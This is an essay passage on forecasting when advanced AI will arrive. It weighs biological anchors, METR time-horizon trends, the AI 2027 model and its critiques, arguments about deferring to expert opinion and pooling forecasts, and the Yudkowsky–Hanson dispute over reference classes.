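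The evolution anchor looks like a quantity of that kind. More than 90% of the computation in it comes from tiny worms called nematodes, and it is hard to see how their nervous systems affect the cost of training an AI. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so the forecast hardly changes if you keep only the most plausible one, a human brain that plans over hours to days. The critic still objects, because an economist who predicted both the Second Coming and an alien landing might also produce a sensible average.

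David Schneider-Joseph, a reader whose comment Alexander highlighted in *Open Thread 422*, found a more specific problem with Cotra's estimate of how much less efficient AI was than the brain, which she put at a factor of about 300, give or take a factor of ten. She compared, among other things, dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of her comparisons had little to do with the AI algorithms of 2020, so someone using them in 2000 or 2040 would have got nearly the same number, even though AI changed enormously in between. This seems to me the best evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because an estimate of how good algorithms are should change as they improve.

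However, when effective computing power grows 10.7-fold a year, misestimating the requirement by a factor of a thousand moves the date by only three years. Poor anchors can therefore still give a usable date, unless they are wrong by ten orders of magnitude, which Cotra could not rule out from biology alone.

Both sides claim support from later developments. Around 2024, developers began getting better results by letting models compute for longer before answering. Alexander regards this as a modest change within the existing approach. His critic thinks it is the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, since GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times the training computation of GPT-4, while each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. So far, Yudkowsky's expectation of dates before 2050 looks better than Cotra's median. But his reasoning allowed for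 either a new method or faster progress with the old one, so early success wouldn't by itself show that he was right about the anchors.

### From time horizons to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project's models start from METR's time horizons, which measure AI systems, instead of from the brain. These horizons come mostly from software tasks. A system's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon because it requires the system to succeed more often.

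The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but the estimated speed depends on which years one includes. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR reported a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. Kokotajlo's estimate in April was four months.

To turn this trend into a date, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon an automated coder needs. If it needs one work-year, or 2,000 hours, and the horizon is now 16 hours, the horizon must grow 125-fold, which is about seven doublings. Requiring three work-years adds another 1.6 doublings.

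| Doubling time | Months to one work-year | Months to three work-years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 20 | 25 |
| Four months | 28 | 34 |
| 196 days | 45 | 55 |

Counting from May 2026, these dates run from January 2028 to December 2030. Tripling the requirement delays the date by five to ten months, while using the slowest doubling time instead of the fastest delays it by more than two years. But forecasters can disagree about the requirement by far more than a factor of three. For *AI 2027*, Lifland required a horizon of ten years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic required a month and a half. That is a difference of more than six doublings, or about two years if each takes four months. Kokotajlo has also changed the horizon he requires.

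The starting point is uncertain too. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Locating a horizon requires tasks that a system usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails, and METR has too few tasks that the best systems usually fail. Sixteen hours is also a 50% horizon, while *AI 2027* used the 80% horizon. The best 80% figure in May was about three hours, and starting from that instead of 16 hours adds 2.4 doublings, or seven to fifteen months.

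Lifland set such a long requirement partly because METR's tasks are easier than real work. They come with clear instructions and often with automatic tests, and the people METR timed were not top experts familiar with the tasks. Real research also involves managing people and choosing which experiments to run. A system with a one-year horizon on METR's tasks could still be unable to replace the staff of an AI company. Nobody has measured the gap between METR's tasks and real work, so the requirement is a judgement, even though the trend comes from data.

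### The *AI 2027* model and titotal's critique

The model behind *AI 2027* forecast the arrival of a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extended the time-horizon trend, starting in 2025 with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave a 40 to 45% probability that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before.

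That small-sounding assumption makes an enormous difference. If the first doubling takes *T* months, the total time for endless doublings is

$$T+0.9T+0.9^2T+\cdots=\frac{T}{1-0.9}=10T$$

When *T* is 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The table compares this with steady doubling. It assumes 2,000 working hours a year and leaves out any help AI gives researchers.

| Required horizon | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
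|---|---|---|
| One and a half months | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | never | 45 months |

On the accelerating curve, the large disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic changes the date by only eight months. The starting horizon matters just as little, as a computational physicist who writes as titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). Even with a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a required horizon of a trillion years, the curve would still predict a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. The original model also fixed the 10% without allowing for uncertainty.

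Titotal didn't think the data could support this choice. He fitted two accelerating curves to METR's eleven data points, and they matched almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. He then drew six curves, each defensible with a plausible story about the data. Their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from mid-2026 to never. He endorsed none of them, and the two fastest already look wrong, since a three-hour horizon in May 2026 is far short of a month and a half of work.

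The newer measurements don't show whether the trend is steady or accelerating. The 80% horizon rose from 15 minutes to about three hours in a little over a year. That increase should take about sixteen months with steady doubling and about fourteen with the accelerating curve. The two-month difference is too small to choose between them, especially since METR changed its tasks during that period.

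Titotal also ran the model backwards and found it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022 because of help from AI, although Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up was between 3% and 30%. In the second method, the forecasters had fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, but their simulation used dates they had chosen themselves. A graph they had shared publicly to illustrate their forecast hadn't come from the model.

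The forecasters accepted several of these criticisms and paid titotal $500. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), they traced the poor backward fit largely to a bug. Fixing the mistakes titotal found made Lifland's median nine months later. Those fixes, together with corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and some of the forecasters' own, moved the median in the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

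They kept the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition. If ordinary progress can produce such an AI with finite computing power, the horizon can't grow only exponentially forever. They also argued that long tasks depend on a few general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can do a thousand-year task should need to learn little more to do a two-thousand-year one. Titotal replied that near the end of the curve, the horizon would have to grow from a thousand work-years to ten thousand in about five weeks, even without AI speeding up research, and he couldn't see what would cause such a jump.

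The infinity argument shows at most that the curve must eventually bend upwards. A forecast of automated coding depends on whether the curve bends between a few hours and a few years, and it could stay exponential throughout that range. The original write-up similarly conceded that it was unclear how much the argument applied to the range in the forecast.

### The revised model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model, the *AI Futures Model*. Its forecast still depends on METR's trend until AI can automate coding, but the trend can now slow down if companies run short of chips, energy, money or staff, and speed up as AI helps researchers.

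Automating coding doesn't automate research, because someone still has to decide what to try. The model represents this separately as *research taste*, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. An automated coder lets a company carry out experiments faster, but the company still has limited computing power to run them. With better taste, it makes more progress from each experiment. Once AI matches the best human researchers in taste too, it can do AI research without them.

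Each advance improves the AI's taste, which makes the next advance easier, but good ideas also become harder to find. If taste improves quickly enough to outweigh this, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last, even with no extra computing power. Otherwise, progress slows until companies can build more computers. In the group's simulations, the step from a superhuman researcher to superintelligence sometimes took months and sometimes stalled until more computing power arrived.

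The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, mainly because it assumed less help from AI before then. The group said these modeling changes had moved its views more than the new evidence had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had moved earlier again. A reader who tried the interactive version found that one setting, which controls whether successive doublings get easier, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The forecast therefore still depends heavily on the question that divided titotal and the forecasters.

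### What a model adds to its author's intuition

One LessWrong commenter thought that if forecasters choose the curve, choose the settings and then adjust the result, they might as well draw the graph by hand. The unused RE-Bench calculation supports this complaint. Another commenter saw the *AI 2027* calculations as a check that the group's broader beliefs didn't contradict obvious trends, and thought it was a mistake to read them as the source of those beliefs.

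The forecasters reply that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". They don't think anyone can avoid the question of when AGI will arrive, because someone who ignores AGI when deciding whether to go to law school is acting as if it were far away. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models* takes a similar position, accepting titotal's technical points but disputing the philosophical conclusions he drew from them. Titotal advised making plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters agree but point out that someone still has to decide which possibilities such a plan should cover.

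They do seem to change their minds because of their models. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that the model's dates were later than his intuition suggested, and that he was mostly going with the model. He still gave some weight to his feeling that an automated coder was no more than five years away. Lifland adjusted toward later dates instead. With his settings, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, and he moved it to mid-2032, largely to allow for mistakes he hadn't found and for possible shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the previous model and thought later developments had justified it.

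The main benefit of a written model over a hunch is that other people can find its mistakes. Cotra wrote down her assumption about algorithms and said how little work she had put into it, so critics could question it and Crox could later test a related model with better data. Titotal could find a bug that shifted the forecast by nine months because the *AI 2027* code was public. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* makes the same point, recommending that people post the wrong answer at length and then improve it when others object.

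This is a good reason to publish a model, but not to believe the first date it produces. Correction can take years, and people may remember the headline long after the authors have changed the inputs. One commenter in the biological anchors dispute once had to forecast the market for carbon-fibre car parts ten years ahead. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed more than a thousand-fold, so he explained that in his report instead of giving a number, and published a flowchart of what might happen and how a company could respond. AI forecasters can likewise show which assumptions produce which dates, as the AI Futures Project does with its interactive model. Readers who can't judge those assumptions still have to decide whose judgement to trust.

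## The case for deferring to the spread of informed opinion

A reader who can't tell which forecaster is right can give some weight to every well-informed one and accept the wide range of dates that results. Advocates of modesty recommend this to the forecasters too, including those who have spent years building a model.

Gregory Lewis, then a researcher on catastrophic biological risks, argued for modesty in 2017. He imagined two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they noticed about one tree. Adam is 80% sure that it's an oak, while Beatrice is 40% sure. Oliver has never seen the tree, but he knows that they are equally reliable, so his best estimate is 60%.

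Lewis thinks Adam should say 60% too, even though Adam has seen the leaves and Oliver hasn't. Adam said 80% because of the leaves, so if he raises the 60% because of them, he counts them twice. Beatrice could lower it with just as much justification.

Lewis concludes that you should give your own opinion no more weight than that of any equally reliable person, and less weight than that of someone who knows the subject better. He also argues statistically that when many people guess the number of sweets in a jar, their errors partly cancel out. If the guesses scatter independently around the true number, the typical error of the average of *n* guesses is the typical error of one guess divided by √*n*, so averaging a hundred guesses cuts the typical error to a tenth.

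AI forecasters aren't independent in this way, since they watch the same benchmarks and read one another's work. If their errors are of similar size and any two of them have a correlation of *r*, averaging multiplies the typical error by

$$\sqrt{r+\frac{1-r}{n}}$$

When *r* is 0.5, averaging five forecasts reduces the error by 23% and averaging a hundred reduces it by 29%, so a large survey of like-minded people is only slightly more accurate than a small one.

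### The equal-weight view

Philosophers call a similar rule the *equal-weight view*. Elga (2006) defended it in *Reflection and Disagreement* with an example about horse racing. Suppose you watch a race with a friend whom you consider your epistemic peer, as good at judging races as you are, and you each see a different horse win. If you can be 70% confident that you were right, you can be 70% confident in each later dispute too. After a hundred disputes, you would believe you had been right about seventy times and conclude that you were the better judge, without ever learning who won any of the races.

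Elga finds this absurd, even if your eyesight is better, because comparing answers gave you no evidence that it is. Any figure above 50% leads to the same result, so you should be 50% confident.

The rule does let you give someone's opinion less weight for reasons you could have recognised before the disagreement. In one case Elga discusses, you and a friend work out the bill for a modest dinner, and you get $28 while your friend gets $280. If asked beforehand, you would have said that an answer that struck you as insane was probably wrong, so you can trust your $28. Likewise, in a dispute about timelines, you can give someone less weight because they haven't seen the latest measurements, but not merely because they disagree with you about the date.

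Elga admits that his view seems to have unwelcome consequences. On any hard question your peers will hold many different opinions, so giving each one equal weight might leave you with no convictions. If you have 99 peers, your own careful thinking accounts for only a hundredth of your opinion.

He denies that the equal-weight view requires people to suspend judgement about nearly everything. The philosopher Jonathan Matheson accepts the sceptical consequences, though he grants that in everyday disputes it is hard to tell who is a peer. For AI timelines, the loss of conviction would be fairly mild, because someone who suspends judgement about the date can still plan with a wide probability distribution.

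Weatherson (2013) argues in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that anyone who accepts the equal-weight view has to become less confident in it, because not everyone accepts it. Lewis answers that we should be modest about everything except modesty itself. He concedes that this exception is inelegant but points out that other theories also run into problems when applied to themselves. The exception is hard to defend on principle, but Weatherson's objection gives Adam no reason to ignore Beatrice.

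### What Aumann's theorem assumes

Advocates of modesty often cite *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976), which proves that two people who start with the same probabilities and update them correctly must agree once their current probabilities are *common knowledge*. Probabilities are common knowledge when each person knows the other's, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two have quite different evidence and don't reveal it.

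Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. To adapt an example of Aumann's, suppose someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Adam and Beatrice estimate the chance that it is a 1 or a 4. The card is in fact a 1. Adam learns only whether the card is in the lower or the upper pair, so he knows it is a 1 or a 2 and says 1/2. Beatrice learns only whether it is a 4, so she knows it isn't and says 1/3. Each knows what kind of information the other receives, and can work out the other's estimate from that.

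Adam can work out that Beatrice's answer is 1/3, and Beatrice can work out that Adam's is 1/2, since either pair would give him that answer. They still disagree. But if they announce their answers in turn, they converge:

1. Beatrice says 1/3. Adam now knows that she has ruled out the 4, and she knows that he knows.
2. Adam says 1/2 again. If he had seen that the card was in the upper pair, he would now know that it was a 3 and would say zero.
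3. Beatrice therefore rules out the 3. Only the 1 and the 2 remain, and she moves to 1/2.

To prove this, let *P* be everything that is still possible given what is common knowledge. Adam's information divides *P* into separate groups of possibilities, and he gives the event the same probability, *a*, in each group, so its probability across all of *P* is also *a*. Beatrice's information divides *P* differently, but by the same reasoning the event's probability across *P* is her figure, *b*. The event has only one probability across *P*, so *a* = *b*.

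In a passage on Econlib, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson conclude that someone's opinion is a powerful summary of everything they know. But it can omit how much they know. Another of Aumann's examples uses a coin that may have any bias, with every bias equally likely. The chance of heads on the next toss is 2/3 after one toss that lands heads, and also 2/3 after four tosses with three heads. Suppose Adam has seen those four tosses, and Beatrice has seen only another toss, which landed tails, so her estimate is 1/3. Averaging their estimates gives 50%, but three heads and two tails support 57%. If they also say how many tosses they saw, they can reach 57% at once.

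The assumption that both people start with the same probabilities matters more for AI. Reasonable people can choose different values for Davidson's first-trial probability, and titotal and the *AI 2027* forecasters drew different curves through the same data. If such disputes come from different starting probabilities rather than different information, the theorem doesn't require agreement.

Aumann noticed that people who respect each other often disagree strongly about probabilities. He suggested that each may suspect the other of a systematic bias, like those Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described. A lasting disagreement shows that at least one of the theorem's assumptions has failed, but it doesn't show which one or who is at fault.

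### How to combine forecasts

Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by some year and another gives it 60%. The simplest way to combine them is the arithmetic mean, which is 35%. Another way is to convert each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and take the geometric mean. The odds are 1/9 and 3/2, so the combined odds are

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{9}\times\frac{3}{2}}\approx 0.41$$

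Converting back gives 0.41/1.41, or 29%. The two methods diverge much further when one forecast is close to zero.

| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 60% | 35% | 29% |
| 1% and 60% | 30.5% | 11% |
| 0.1% and 60% | 30% | 4% |

If a sceptic lowers their forecast from 1% to 0.1%, the arithmetic mean barely changes, though the move takes about as much evidence as going from 10% to 1%. The geometric mean is more sensitive to the change, which is an advantage if the sceptic has that evidence and a drawback if they simply meant "very unlikely". A single forecast of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other forecasts are.

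When combining several people's whole timelines, it is better to average the probabilities they give each date than to average the dates. If one person is sure of 2030 and another is sure of 2050, the average date is 2040, which both of them reject. Averaging the probabilities gives 2030 and 2050 a 50% chance each, which preserves the disagreement.

Sometimes the pooled forecast should be more extreme than any of the forecasts in it. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each finds separate evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. Someone who has both pieces of evidence should be more confident than either of them. If *s* is the starting odds and *x* and *y* are the odds the two people reached, the combined odds are *xy*/*s*, provided their evidence is independent. Here *s* is 1, so the combined odds are 7/3 × 7/3, or about 5.4, a probability of 84%. If they had both read the same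 report, the pooled forecast would stay at 70%. If their evidence partly overlaps, one can raise the pooled odds to a power between 1 and 2, and a power of 1.5 gives 78%.

"More extreme" here means further from where the forecasters started, which may be towards 50%. If two people start at 5% and each move to 20% because of separate evidence, the combined figure is 54%. Someone who squared the pooled odds and ignored the starting point would get 6%, a move in the wrong direction. AI forecasters share so much of their evidence that there is usually little reason to adjust a pooled timeline like this.

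They also hear one another's conclusions, so a pool can count one opinion several times. Suppose a third person, Charlie, examines the oak and gives it 40%. The average of the three independent impressions (80%, 40% and 40%) is 53%. But if Beatrice has already moved to 60% after hearing Adam, and reports only that figure, Charlie averages 80%, 60% and 40% and gets 60%, which counts Adam's opinion one and a half times. Beatrice can prevent this by also reporting her independent impression of 40%, which is the figure Charlie should use in the average.

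Deference can also harm the group. In one reader's unpublished simulation, people took turns guessing a cow's weight, and each combined their own observation with the average guess so far. Individual guesses were most accurate when the average counted for about 78% of each guess, but the more people deferred, the longer the crowd took to find the right answer. The economist Scott Sumner deals with this by arguing for his own theories in his research, but he thinks that if he were dictator he should carry out the policy most economists support.

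### Ord's broad timelines

In 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord applied this reasoning to AI and argued that most people should have "broad timelines", rather than short or long ones. His main reason is that very capable, well-informed people still disagree. Anyone with a narrow range of dates has to think their peers are very unlikely to see more clearly than they do, although Ord reckons that peers do so half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no single person is well placed to judge all their evidence.

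Ord also argues that the experts themselves are less certain than people assume. He uses Kokotajlo, a known advocate of short timelines, as an example.

| | Ord | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Median | 2038 | 2030 |
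| Middle 80% of the probability | 3 to 100 years away | 2027 to after 2050 |

Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that the milestone would arrive by then. Ord also divided the forecast by American presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for dates after January 2037. People who hear only "2030" will probably imagine a much narrower range, something like 2029 to 2031. Kokotajlo has since moved his median earlier.

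Even so, people who follow the advice to have broad timelines must still decide where to put the middle of the distribution, and they can disagree a great deal about the near future. Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, while Kokotajlo gave his milestone more than an even chance over roughly the same period. Their definitions differ, but probably not by enough to account for the whole gap.

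Anyone who pools forecasts to find the middle has to decide whose to include. Ord suggests that it would be reasonable to combine three 2023 forecasts of when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI. Kokotajlo has since moved later and Erdil earlier, which is encouraging for anyone who averaged them. But a reader who pooled the Forecasting Research Institute's panel instead would expect AGI much later, and modesty gives no obvious reason to prefer the three individuals to the panel.

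Ord is mainly interested in what people should do while they are uncertain. He estimates that a new book takes about five years to have much influence. If the chance of transformative AI by then is one in five, the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He therefore thinks people working on AI safety may be neglecting slow projects, such as founding a research field, though he wants governments to prepare more for AI arriving early.

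Greenblatt agrees with many of Ord's points but thinks most people should concentrate on short timelines. He gives about a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. Deferring to other experts makes his distribution slightly wider and his median somewhat later, but it also raises his probability of very short timelines, so it doesn't change his plans much. He usually publishes figures closer to his own impression, so that others don't defer to figures he has already adjusted toward other experts' views.

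His main argument is that work aimed at short timelines achieves more. Fewer people are working on the problem now, the near future is easier to plan for because less will have changed, and he thinks early AI would be more dangerous. He also expects work aimed at short timelines to be more useful if AI takes longer than work aimed at long timelines would be if AI arrives soon.

Suppose short timelines are only 25% likely to be right, but an hour of work aimed at them would then do four times as much good as an hour aimed at longer timelines would do if those were right. The expected value of an hour is 4 × 0.25 = 1 if it is aimed at short timelines and 0.75 if it is aimed at longer ones. Ord could accept Greenblatt's probabilities and still reject the factor of four, because slow projects can grow. His example is Giving What We Can, a charity pledge organisation he helped launch in 2009,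 which more than 10,000 people have joined. This part of their dispute is about how useful different kinds of work are, so averaging timelines can't settle it.

### Kelly on weighing the evidence itself

Elga complained that opponents of his equal-weight view could manufacture confidence in their own ability. Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*, objected that the equal-weight view leaves out whether the evidence supports what the peers believe. Suppose the evidence for some claim supports a probability of 20%, but two careless peers reach 70% and 90%, then split the difference and settle on 80%. The equal-weight view treats 80% as the reasonable response, although neither peer had a good reason for anything near it.

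Under Kelly's alternative, the *Total Evidence View*, the right response depends on both the original evidence and the evidence that other people's opinions provide. In 2005 he had put more emphasis on who had judged the evidence correctly. In its most extreme form, that position lets someone who got it right ignore a peer's disagreement. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* calls it extremely implausible that a peer's disagreement should leave one's confidence unchanged. The Total Evidence View avoids this objection because it gives the peer's opinion some weight.

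Both sides usually think they have judged the evidence correctly. So Kelly may be right about what makes a belief reasonable, but Adam and Beatrice can't use his account to find out which of them is being reasonable. *More hope for conciliationism* describes the resulting puzzle, which is that you seem to ignore part of your evidence whether you change your mind or stick to your position.

Kelly's view is most useful when there is something specific to check. For example, a reader of Cotra's report could have noticed that her main source on algorithms implied faster progress than her model assumed. That was a reason to expect AI sooner, and a reader who only counted opinions would have missed it. Simply feeling that the 2050s were too late would not have been a comparable reason to doubt her forecast.

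### Whether outsiders can tell when institutions fail

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) argues against modesty. He claims that a consensus deserves trust only where somebody benefits from correcting its mistakes. If a company's shares are obviously overpriced, traders can make money by betting against them, so an amateur who thinks they have found such a company is probably wrong. But central bank officials don't get rich by correcting a bad policy. Yudkowsky thought the Bank of Japan had kept money too tight for years, and that an outsider who understood its incentives could recognise the mistake.

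He also rejects treating yourself as an average member of the people who think they reason well. Crackpots belong to that group, but someone who has studied common errors and practised avoiding them has extra information about their own reliability and should use it. Otherwise, he argues, you should give yourself about a one-in-three chance of being asleep now, because dreamers also think they are awake.

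Yudkowsky once asked a defender of averaging why he didn't believe in God, as most people do. The man replied, "Just no." To Yudkowsky this showed that even modest people trust their own reasoning on some questions. Lewis, however, applies modesty to this question too. He gives the existence of God about a 10% chance, after taking into account that believers rarely reach their belief independently and that better-informed people are more often atheists. Whether or not that figure is right, it shows that modesty doesn't require counting everyone's opinion equally.

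Lewis replies that Yudkowsky's position requires both that experts fail badly in many fields and that outsiders can reliably tell which ones. Suppose experts are badly wrong in 10 of 100 fields, and an outsider suspects 8 of those but also 18 of the 90 sound ones. The outsider has spotted most of the failures, but is right in only 8 of 26 disputes with the experts, or 31%.

Lewis thinks the actual record is no better than this. He found two successes in Yudkowsky's book and considered both weak, because the argument about the Bank of Japan came from a recognised authority and the other example was a medical treatment that had worked for one person. He compares good contrarians to venture capitalists, whose bold bets succeed more often than chance but still usually fail. He therefore treats a good contrarian's opinion as a reason to investigate and to trust the consensus less, but not to adopt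 the contrarian's view. One researcher who replied to Lewis credited Yudkowsky with several striking successes but agreed that he too readily assumed institutions were failing.

Lewis concedes that the community around LessWrong has had one big win, on AI. Its members' views therefore deserve some extra weight in this dispute, though taking AI seriously early is different from predicting when it will arrive.

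Yudkowsky defers when he has seen someone's judgement prove better than his own. He once spent about two months writing a lesson on how to abandon failing projects, while his colleague Anna Salamon wanted to find volunteers and improvise one immediately. He had heard her reasons and still thought he was more likely to be right. His lesson failed, and he became much more reluctant to disagree with her once she had heard his arguments. He also expects a physicist to know more about photons than he does. He would take general modesty seriously if its advocates began to outperform everyone else.

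Lewis also concedes that modesty helps less where nobody has much expertise, or where one can't identify the experts without understanding the subject. AI timelines have both problems. Deciding how much weight to give economists, AI scientists and superforecasters requires some view of whether the remaining obstacles are economic or technical, so even a modest forecaster needs something like a causal model. Lewis suggests that people in this position work out for themselves which considerations matter and defer to others on how much each one counts.

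Lewis also accepts that someone may have noticed something the experts have missed. The natural test is to publish the point and see whether the experts change their minds. After titotal published his critique, the *AI 2027* forecasters corrected several mistakes but kept the accelerating curve. By Lewis's standard, titotal should have become somewhat less sure of his objection to the curve. Yudkowsky would first want to know whether the forecasters had good reasons for keeping it.

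## Whether AI has a usable reference class

Yudkowsky and Hanson were already arguing about reference classes for AI in October 2005 on extropy-chat, a mailing list about radical future technologies. They were discussing Kahneman and Lovallo's paper. Yudkowsky wrote that an outside view needs data that are nearly *independent and identically distributed*, meaning that each case is drawn separately from the same source. He thought no past situation was similar enough to AI, and concluded, "There *is* no outside view of when AI will arrive." He thought causal reasoning couldn't supply a date either.

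Hanson replied that the paper set no such condition. He proposed a class of events that someone had predicted while saying nothing else was like them. AI would belong to this class because it seemed unprecedented. Researchers could count how many of these events happened, measure how long they took, and use other facts about the predictions to refine the estimate.

Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, objected that Hanson had picked this class after hearing the question, when he already had a good idea of what the data would look like. He asked why Hanson shouldn't use predictions about technology instead, or predictions by people whose names end in N. No list of unprecedented predictions existed, so whoever compiled one would have to decide what counted. Someone who expected such predictions to fail would probably think of failures first.

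Kahneman's textbook team had much less room for this, because there was an obvious class of similar projects. Yudkowsky thought an outside view should always be that easy to find. He refused to list criteria for an obvious class, because people would bend each one to suit their case.

Hanson (2005), in a reply also titled *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, quoted Kahneman and Lovallo's warning that people treat important decisions as unique even when they have information about similar ones. He agreed that it causes bias to leave out cases because of how they would change the result. But he thought inside views were so often bad that "even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement". As evidence, he cited simple linear models, which add up a few facts with fixed weights and often beat experts' intuition.

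Those formulas are weaker support than they seem. In a later comment on *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky pointed out that the formulas in one well-known set of medical studies combined the experts' own ratings of different parts of the problem. Unlike Hanson's reference class, these formulas relied on someone who knew medicine to choose what to rate, and they could be checked on many patients.

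### Rival classes, rival forecasts

By 2010 the argument had moved to LessWrong. A user called taw had dismissed the "singularity" because every earlier belief in a coming new world had allegedly been wrong. Yudkowsky usually used the term to mean a runaway increase in machine intelligence. Hanson compared AI to earlier jumps in economic growth. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a reference class, it would be huge changes in how complex designs come about, such as the origin of life.

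| Reference class | Past cases | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Events predicted as unlike anything before (Hanson, 2005) | Hanson suggested collecting them | None until someone counts |
| Beliefs in a coming new world (taw) | Prophecies of a good or evil new age | It won't happen, because the alleged success rate is 0% |
| Jumps to faster growth (Hanson) | Animal brains, humans, farming, industry | The economy starts doubling every week or two |
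| Changes in how designs come about (Yudkowsky) | The origin of life, the start of human design | Anyone who expects things to go on much as before will be far too cautious |

The 0% is hard to defend. Several readers answered that the Industrial Revolution did bring a new world, and one added that many industrialists had understood this at the time. Even if every past prophecy had failed, that wouldn't justify 0%. By Laplace's rule, after a hundred failures and no successes, the next prophecy has about a 1% chance of coming true.

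Hanson's class of growth jumps and Yudkowsky's class of changes in design include only events that happened, and leave out any that people expected but that never came. We might use them to estimate how fast or how large the next change will be, but not how likely it is. Taw's class does bear on likelihood, but it consists of beliefs, so its success rate depends heavily on who was making the predictions and why.

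Yudkowsky called this kind of argument *reference class tennis*, because each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own. In one reply to taw, the writer put taw's scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, and said that class also had a success rate of zero.

Yudkowsky also complained that any outcome would seem to fit one of the reference classes afterwards. People could compare one AI project suddenly pulling ahead of the world to the origin of life, and a speedup of the whole economy to the start of farming. If nothing happened, they could compare the excitement to the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel. None of these comparisons would have helped anyone predict which outcome would happen.

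### The same-barrel test

Yudkowsky accepted using base rates to predict when a student will finish homework. He imagined a student who had planned to finish the last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days before the deadline, but had finished them 1, 1 and 2 days before. If the student now planned to finish 8 days early, Yudkowsky would bet on 1 day. He compared this to drawing another ball from a barrel after many similar draws. His test was whether the new case differs from the past cases no more than they differ from each other. He called a comparison that fails this test an analogy instead of an outside view.

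The test works well for homework, but a class can pass too easily if its members differ enough from each other. Farming has little in common with half a billion years of growth in animal brains, so AI may be no more different from either than they are from each other. Yudkowsky thought the differences were too large for Hanson's extrapolation. Excluding such classes also requires checking whether there are many past cases and whether they turned out alike. Hanson has only three speed-ups, and his two models give different answers about whether they were similar in size.

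Even for homework, choosing a reference class takes some judgement, since one could count the last three assignments or every assignment since primary school. But most reasonable choices give similar forecasts for homework, whereas for AI the forecasts range from no change to an economy that doubles every fortnight.

In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter argued that outside views had worked over decades too. For example, people had feared that coal would run out in the 1890s, but someone who ignored the details and assumed steady economic growth would have been right. Yudkowsky suspected that the examples were cherry-picked and offered nuclear weapons, the moon landing and the internet as counterexamples. Someone who assumed that unprecedented things never happen would have failed to predict them. Since both sides chose their examples from memory, neither list shows how often the method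 works.

### How well grounded the concepts are

Hanson thought it unfair to say that he wanted to end the argument. In his comments on *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he pointed out that he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's views and had done much more than project the next growth jump. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson didn't usually try to cut off debate, but maintained that one post from 2008 had tried to, by treating further argument as a way of showing off inside knowledge.

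Hanson also saw inside and outside views as parts of a continuum rather than two separate things. Where a view falls depends on its *abstractions*, the general concepts people use to group cases and draw conclusions. Towards the outside end, people use surface features widely known to be informative. Towards the inside end, they use concepts about how something works internally and need longer chains of inference. For Hanson, the main issue was how well grounded those concepts were. He asked Yudkowsky to explain what details the terms "intelligence" and "self-improving" left out, why it was reasonable to ignore those details, and how well other people had done when relying on those terms.

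Yudkowsky wanted to remove the labels and list the underlying events. He thought Hanson's doubling times, without the shared label "growth mode", suggested very little about a machine that improves itself.

Hanson's questions are fair, because economists can measure output, while "self-improvement" had little record of successful use in forecasting. But people can also draw opposite conclusions from well-grounded surface features. Hanson thought the obvious outside view of meeting aliens was to look at previous contacts. Yudkowsky asked why we shouldn't instead extend the trend towards more peaceful contact as technology advances, which would suggest very friendly aliens. Both suggestions rely on the history of contact, so someone has to explain which pattern in it should continue.

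### The reference class problem in general

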